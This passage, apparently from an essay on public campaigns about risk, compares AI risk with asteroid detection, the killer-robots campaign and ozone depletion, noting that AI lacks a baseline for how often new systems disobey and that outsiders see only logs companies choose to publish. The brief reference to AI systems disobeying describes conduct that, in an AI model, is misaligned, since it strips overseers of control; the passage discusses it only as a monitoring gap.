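A campaign can succeed even if it lacks one of these things. Hardly anyone had felt the effects of an asteroid when Congress asked for a search, but the search was cheap and no industry lost money by it. The campaign against killer robots named a cause and a remedy, but could not overcome governments that wanted the weapons.

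AI risk also lacks a baseline, which is harder to supply. Observers at Halley Bay could recognise an abnormal spring because they had a long record of ozone measurements. AI companies replace their systems every few months, and nobody knows how often a new kind of system should be expected to disobey. A second record would help too, as satellite data did for ozone, but outsiders usually see only the logs that AI companies choose to publish.

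AI also has no obvious equivalent of giving up spray cans. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one of them explained, "Who is going to ask me?"
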